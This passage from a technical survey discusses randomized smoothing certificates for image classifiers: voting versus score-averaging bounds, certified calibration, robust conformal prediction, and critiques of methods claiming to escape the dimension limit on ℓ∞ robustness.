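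The reviewer also pointed out that the CDF certificate would have to beat ordinary voting, not just the baseline, to justify averaging scores. Reviewers had also asked for a second dataset, and the final version added the ImageNet results, an alternate proof and a comparison with a best-case baseline. None of these additions settles whether averaging scores certifies labels better than voting does.

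The two formulas give a partial answer. These examples, which are not from the paper, have two labels, a σ of 0.25 and no sampling error.

| Scores for the winning label | Radius from votes | Radius from average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, as in the worked example | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 on 60% of copies, 0.45 on 40% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 0.55 on 95% of copies, 0 on 5% | 0.41 | 0.08 |

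Averaging gives the stronger certificate when the base classifier is confident on the copies it gets right and nearly undecided on the others. Voting does better when most copies agree by a narrow margin and a few disagree strongly. Only experiments can show which pattern is more common in trained networks, but averaging is at a disadvantage because its sampling allowance is larger. In the first example, 100,000 copies still certify 0.41 by voting but only 0.34 by averaging. Voting is probably the better choice for anyone who needs only the label, unless a test on their own network favours averaging.

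### When the scores are miscalibrated

The same review raised the problem of calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. Neural networks often aren't, and Kumar and colleagues accept that one shouldn't read the networks' scores as probabilities of being right. A certificate that the average confidence stays above 0.6 holds however poorly calibrated the network is, but a doctor or a lender can't use it to work out how often such predictions are wrong.

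Emde and colleagues address this by using the confidence certificates to certify calibration over a whole dataset. One of their measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The voting certificate guarantees that the predicted labels can't change within the radius, so the outcomes can't change either. The worst score therefore occurs when every correct prediction has the lowest confidence its certificate allows and every wrong one has the highest.

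A tighter confidence bound gives a much lower worst-case Brier score. If the label in the worked example is correct, the prediction contributes 0.07 to the score without an attack. At distance 0.25, its worst-case contribution is 0.42 with the baseline bound and 0.16 with the CDF bound. Emde and colleagues used the baseline bound in their Brier experiments, where the certified score of models with little noise roughly doubled at a radius of 0.25. They switched to the CDF bound for later experiments because it was significantly tighter.

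Emde and colleagues also estimate the worst-case calibration error. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions of similar confidence. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was 10.9% at a radius of 0.05 and 49.3% at 0.5. Training on attacks against calibration reduced the estimate at 0.5 to 41.3%. Emde and colleagues call these figures approximate, and they are not guarantees. The solver searches for the largest error that the certificates allow, and if it stops before reaching the maximum, the true worst case is higher than the reported number.

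In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) work on the same problem for medical images. They state that smoothing gives no guarantee on confidence, and they cite neither Kumar and colleagues nor Emde and colleagues. Their method takes the gradient of the confidence at the input and assumes that the confidence changes no faster anywhere else within the radius. That assumption can fail badly for a very confident network, because its gradient may be close to zero at the input and much larger a short distance away.

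The bound is an estimate of the worst case, not a proof, and it sometimes failed in their tests. They divided predictions into bins by confidence and checked whether the calibration error in each bin stayed below the bound. With vision transformers and test data similar to the calibration data, the error stayed below the bound in 90% to 99% of bins, depending on the model and the attack. The baselines they compared with mostly stayed below 50%. The method also needs no retraining.

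### From scores to sets of labels

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kumar, Levine and Feizi later applied smoothing to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Other researchers used the score certificates in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels instead of one. It records the scores of the correct labels on held-out images and picks a threshold that, say, 90% of them reach. For a new image, it returns every label whose score reaches the threshold. The set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, even if the scores are miscalibrated, provided the new images resemble the held-out ones.

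An attacker can break this guarantee by pushing the correct label's score below the threshold. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) prevent this by computing, for each label, an upper bound on the average score that any image within the radius of the input could have. They keep the label if this bound reaches the threshold. If the original image is within that radius, the bound also applies to its score, so the robust set contains every label that the original would have received.

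Here, a looser bound produces larger sets. An earlier method by Gendler and colleagues used only the average score, which is equivalent to using the upper version of Theorem 1. Zargarbashi and colleagues replaced it with the upper version of Theorem 2, crediting Kumar and colleagues for the formula. In the worked example, the highest possible average at distance 0.25 is 0.95 by the baseline and 0.79 by the CDF bound. With a threshold of 0.85, the label would stay in the set under the baseline but not under the CDF bound.

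The CDF bound gave smaller sets in all of Zargarbashi and colleagues' comparisons, and the advantage grew with the radius. With an allowance for sampling error from 10,000 copies, the average-only method returned nearly all ten CIFAR-10 labels at large radii, while the CDF sets stayed small. The allowance also enlarged the CDF sets, from an average of 4.5 labels to 7.3 in a test where the attacker could alter every held-out image by up to 0.25. Zargarbashi and colleagues also extended the CDF bound to binary data such as graphs, where the noise flips bits.

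They reduced the computing time by applying the bounds to the held-out images instead of the new ones. Lowering the correct labels' scores on the held-out images lowers the threshold, which makes the guarantee stricter, and new images then need only their ordinary average scores. For 204 held-out and 100 new CIFAR-10 images, this cut the time from 3.08 to 0.94 seconds.

Later work on robust conformal prediction has focused on using fewer noisy copies. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) starts from the 2024 theorem on robust sets, and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number of copies to one. The 2026 method by Zargarbashi and colleagues approves an input with one model call. It uses the bound from a single probability, which has the same form as Theorem 1. The distribution of scores around an input can't be estimated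 from one noisy copy, so these methods lose the information that made the CDF bound tighter.

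## Judging methods that claim to get round the dimension limit

Kumar and colleagues proved their limit for i.i.d. noise. Two other proofs from 2020 rule out most other kinds of noise as a way round it.

### Proofs for other kinds of noise

Blum and colleagues worked out how much noise a certificate needs. If it guarantees a radius ε for every base classifier whose p1 exceeds p2 by more than δ, then shifting the noise by any amount within that radius can change the probability of any event by at most δ. Otherwise, a base classifier built on that event would break the guarantee. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the input by an ℓ2 distance of ε√d in at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions, and the noise has to be large enough to hide all of these shifts. For any p above 2, at least 99% of the coordinates need a noise variance that grows as d^(1 − 2/p). In ℓ∞, σ therefore has to grow as √d.

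This theorem allows noise that is asymmetric or correlated between coordinates, but its constant is loose. For a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet at p1 = 0.99 with two classes, it requires a σ of only about 0.06, whereas Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 1 requires 1.7. A classifier can still be useful under large noise, as the pixel-averaging example showed.

Yang and colleagues made a similar objection, and their theorem includes a usefulness condition. It requires that, for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier gives a label probabilities under noise that differ by at least t between the two inputs. Suppose also that any label with probability 1/2 + s at an input keeps at least 1/2 everywhere within distance ε. If s is small enough compared with t, then for p above 2, ε can be at most a constant times 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), the same rate as in Kumar and colleagues' theorem.

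Their proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to noise distributions. Roughly, it compares a single step along one coordinate axis with d steps, one along each axis, each forward or backward at random. In ℓ∞, the d steps together go no further than a single step. In the space of probability distributions, a general inequality implies that d such steps go at least about √d times as far as one. No map between the two spaces can therefore preserve these distances, and the mismatch reduces the certificate by a factor of √d.

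In ℓ∞, the usefulness condition that Yang and colleagues call very mild is stronger than it looks, because two images are already at distance 1 if a single pixel is black in one and white in the other. A classifier can still recognise the picture when noise hides that pixel. So the theorem doesn't exclude useful classifiers whose noise grows with resolution, although comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet suggests that the noise can't grow much for real photographs.

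Yang and colleagues describe their result as more general than that of Kumar and colleagues because it covers any smoothing distribution. That is correct, but they leave their constants unspecified, including how close p1 must be to 1/2, so nobody can use their theorem to check a particular radius. Kumar and colleagues' formula gives a number for any p1 of at least 1/2. Yang and colleagues' proof also assumes two classes, and they leave open whether a scheme designed for many classes could do better. Existing certificates compare two labels at a time, so the limit still applies to them.

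### Does the ℓ2 radius shrink too?

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, extended the limit to ℓ2, for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. Their bound on the certified radius is

5/√d · L,

where L is the length that a noise vector stays below with probability p1 (apart from a correction of less than one in a million). They summarise this as a radius that scales as 1/√d, and later papers repeat that the ℓ2 radius shrinks with dimension.

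For Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, the bound stays nearly constant as the dimension d grows. The length of a Gaussian noise vector is close to σ√d, so L grows as √d and cancels the factor in front. At p1 = 0.99 the bound is 5.15σ on CIFAR-10 and 5.02σ on ImageNet, compared with a certified radius of 2.33σ on both. The plot on the poster by Wu and colleagues shows a falling bound because it sets σ = 1/√d (0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for ImageNet), which makes any radius proportional to σ fall as d grows.

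The correct reading is that the ℓ2 radius can't grow with dimension unless σ or p1 does.

### A test for new methods

All these limits assume that the certificate uses only label probabilities and that the attacker may make any change up to the certified radius in the stated norm. Readers can therefore assess each new method by asking which assumption it drops.

If it drops neither, it can improve on Gaussian noise only by a constant factor or by raising σ or p1. These gains may be useful, but they don't change how the radius depends on dimension. A quick check is to put the same σ and p1 into the old and new formulas, once with d = 3,072 and once with d = 150,528. If the ratio of the new radius to the old is the same at both dimensions, the limit still applies.

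If the method does drop a premise, the next question is what replaces it. Extra information about the base classifier might come from measurement with a stated error, from how the network is built, or from an unchecked assumption. A certificate that relies on an unchecked assumption gives a guarantee only if the assumption holds.

Extra information about a classifier also has to rule out the worst-case classifiers behind the limit. The CDF certificate for confidence uses much more information than a single probability, but its worst case is still built from nested half-spaces, so its ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d, like those of the other certificates.

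### Noise that varies between inputs or pixels

Kumar and colleagues recommended input-dependent noise, but it does not by itself drop either premise, and Yang and colleagues' proof covers it. Súkeník and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian noise with the same p1 and the same σ at the input being certified, letting σ vary between inputs never gives a larger radius than keeping it constant. So any benefit has to come from choosing a σ that suits each input better.

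High dimension greatly limits that choice, because Gaussian noise distributions of slightly different widths become easy to tell apart. The length of a noise vector has a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ in any high dimension. Suppose σ rises by 1% between two neighbouring inputs. On CIFAR-10 the typical length rises by 0.55σ, and a classifier that used only the length would identify the right distribution 65% of the time. On ImageNet the length rises by 3.9σ, and the classifier would be right 99.7% of the time. The certificate has to allow for a base classifier that switches labels based on this length.

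Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give every pixel its own σ, for example adding less noise in the centre of the image than at the edges. This may raise p1, but the method keeps both premises. The smallest σ sets the certified radius, and their ℓ∞ formula for Gaussian noise still divides by √d.

They also report a second quantity, which replaces the smallest σ with the geometric mean of all of them. If half the pixels have σ = 0.1 and half have σ = 1, then at p1 = 0.99 the ℓ2 radius is 0.23 and the second quantity is 0.74. The second quantity describes the volume of the certified region, and Hong and colleagues say it isn't a formal guarantee. An attacker can target the pixels that have little noise. Hong and colleagues advertise improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii, and anyone using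 such figures should check which of the two quantities they refer to.

The guarantee has a more serious problem in the version of their method that chooses the noise separately for each input. The proof assumes that the noise is chosen using the clean input and stays fixed while the attacker changes that input. But a deployed system receives only the altered input and would compute its noise from that, so the proof doesn't cover the deployed classifier. Their other two versions avoid this problem because they use the same noise pattern for every image.

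### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some systems throw away noisy copies that look unrealistic or that the network is unsure about, and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that putting these vote shares into the usual formula can give a false certificate.

Suppose a filter discards nine copies out of ten, and label A wins 90% of those that remain. The usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But those label A copies are only 9% of the total, and the share that survives the filter can change when the input moves. In one of their examples, the formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the label changes at a distance of 0.10. They prove that for any winning share between 1/2 and 1, some filter makes the label change arbitrarily close to the input. They also found label changes inside the supposed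 radii of a published confidence filter.

Counting the discarded copies in the total corrects the error. In the example, if one rival label receives all the other surviving votes, the probabilities are 0.09 and 0.01 and the valid radius is 0.49σ. The usual formula is valid without this correction if the set of retained copies is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A filter that keeps only copies with every pixel between 0 and 1 meets this condition. In both cases the radius has the ordinary Gaussian form, so filtering can change the probabilities, but the ℓ∞ radius is still divided by √d.

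### Measuring more than the vote

Other methods drop the first premise by collecting more information about the base classifier. Some measure the gradient of the vote share, which is how fast the share changes as the input moves. The worst-case half-space has the steepest gradient possible for its p1, so measuring a smaller gradient rules out that case. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, as did the four Maryland researchers in a separate paper that year. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, describe the gains as relatively marginal in practice and note that these methods need many samples. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier method that used many statistics of the base classifier was 100 times slower than using p1 alone.

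Li and colleagues instead take a second vote under a different smoothing distribution. In their main theorem, the second distribution contains only the shorter noise vectors from the first. Suppose the base classifier makes no errors on noise vectors shorter than some length, and a fixed share of Gaussian noise, say half, is shorter than that. Then for large enough d, the certified ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d. The table compares this minimum with ordinary Gaussian voting at p1 = 0.99. MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

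| Input | d | ℓ2, voting | ℓ2, double sampling | ℓ∞, voting | ℓ∞, double sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 2.3σ | 0.56σ | 0.083σ | 0.02σ |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.3σ | 1.1σ | 0.042σ | 0.02σ |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 2.3σ | 7.8σ | 0.006σ | 0.02σ |

The theorem doesn't state how large d must be, so these figures only illustrate the formula. The proved minimum exceeds the radius from voting once d passes about 13,500, the size of a colour image 67 pixels wide and high. Under the label-probability limit, the ℓ∞ radius would have to shrink as d grows. Here it doesn't, so the extra information does get round the limit. But the proved minimum reaches 8/255 only when σ is about 1.6.

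The result also depends on the shape of the noise. Li and colleagues use noise with a uniformly random direction and a widely varying length. They call it generalized Gaussian, but it differs from the i.i.d. family of the same name in Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 2. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet setting, the middle 80% of noise vectors have lengths between 0.66 and 1.29 times σ√d. An attack of length r is nearly perpendicular to most noise vectors, so adding it changes a vector's length from L to about √(L² + r²). When the lengths are widely spread, r has to be a sizeable fraction of σ√d to push many vectors across the boundary of the error-free region. Ordinary Gaussian noise vectors have lengths within a few σ of one another, so an r of order σ·d^(1/4) is enough. Li and colleagues prove that with ordinary Gaussian noise, no certificate can achieve a radius that grows in proportion to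 √d.

The weak point is the requirement of no errors, which sampling can never establish. Li and colleagues use 50,000 copies for each vote. Even if all 50,000 short-noise copies receive the right label, the lower bound is only 0.99985, and the certificate must hold even if the remaining 0.015% falls where it does the most damage. In their simulations, allowing for this possible error quickly suppressed the √d growth.

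In practice, the remaining gain is modest. At an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, the share of images with a correct, certified label rose from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet. At radius 0.5, the gain was 1.4 percentage points on both datasets. These comparisons use Li and colleagues' own noise for both certificates. They acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise, with strong training and a single vote, does about as well or slightly better.

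The second vote matters more than the noise shape alone. In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied two related noise families. For one of them, they derived an exact formula for the radius, which converges to the ordinary Gaussian radius as d grows.

### Building the information into the classifier

A designer can also guarantee that the base classifier ignores some changes, instead of measuring whether it does. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, keep only the 450 directions, out of 3,072, in which CIFAR-10 training images vary most. They add noise within those directions, rebuild the image and classify it. A change perpendicular to all 450 directions has no effect, however large it is.

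This protects against real attacks. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an ordinary network by changing images only in directions in which images hardly vary. When they allowed changes roughly four times as large in ℓ∞ as a standard attack's, they succeeded about as often. The method's accuracy depends on images lying close to a low-dimensional subspace, but its certificate is valid for any input.

The headline result is that the median certified region on CIFAR-10 has a volume of at least 10^(−3175), compared with 10^(−4377) for ordinary smoothing, while accuracy falls from 87.8% to 85.8%. A ball in 3,072 dimensions would gain that much volume if its radius grew by a factor of 2.5. But the certified region doesn't grow evenly. Within the 450 directions, the radii are similar to those of ordinary smoothing, and an attacker can use those directions. Brightening the whole image is almost certainly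 among them, since brightness is one of the main ways photographs differ. Kumar and colleagues' proof uses this attack, so the ℓ∞ radius probably still shrinks as 1/√d.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each image into two halves instead. (The 2025 method called Dual Randomized Smoothing is a different one.) From every 2 × 2 block of pixels, one half takes one diagonal and the other half takes the other. A separate classifier votes on each half, and the system adds up the two vote shares. If the winning label has probabilities pl and pr in the two halves, the certified ℓ2 radius is

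σ/√2 · (Φ⁻¹(pl) + Φ⁻¹(pr)).

When the probabilities are equal, this is √2 times the ordinary radius. The gain comes from the fact that neither classifier receives the whole image. An attacker has to change both halves, or change one of them a great deal, to overturn the result.

Xia and colleagues also claim that, for halves with m and n pixels, their upper bound falls as 1/√m + 1/√n, more slowly than 1/√d. But when m = n = d/2, that sum is about 2.8/√d, which falls at the same rate with a larger constant. They also plot the bound with σ = 1/√d, as Wu and colleagues did. At a fixed σ, neither the old ℓ2 radius nor the new one shrinks with d, and their ratio is √2 at every resolution.

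A factor of √2 is still useful because it lets the system reach the same radius with less noise. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that half an image is usually enough to recognise the object. At radius 0.5, with ordinary noise training, the share of images classified correctly and certified rose from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet. Each noisy copy needs two classifier runs. In ℓ∞, at σ = 0.25 and p1 = 0.99, splitting raises the radius from 2.7/255 to 3.8/255 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.4/255 to 0.5/255 on ImageNet.
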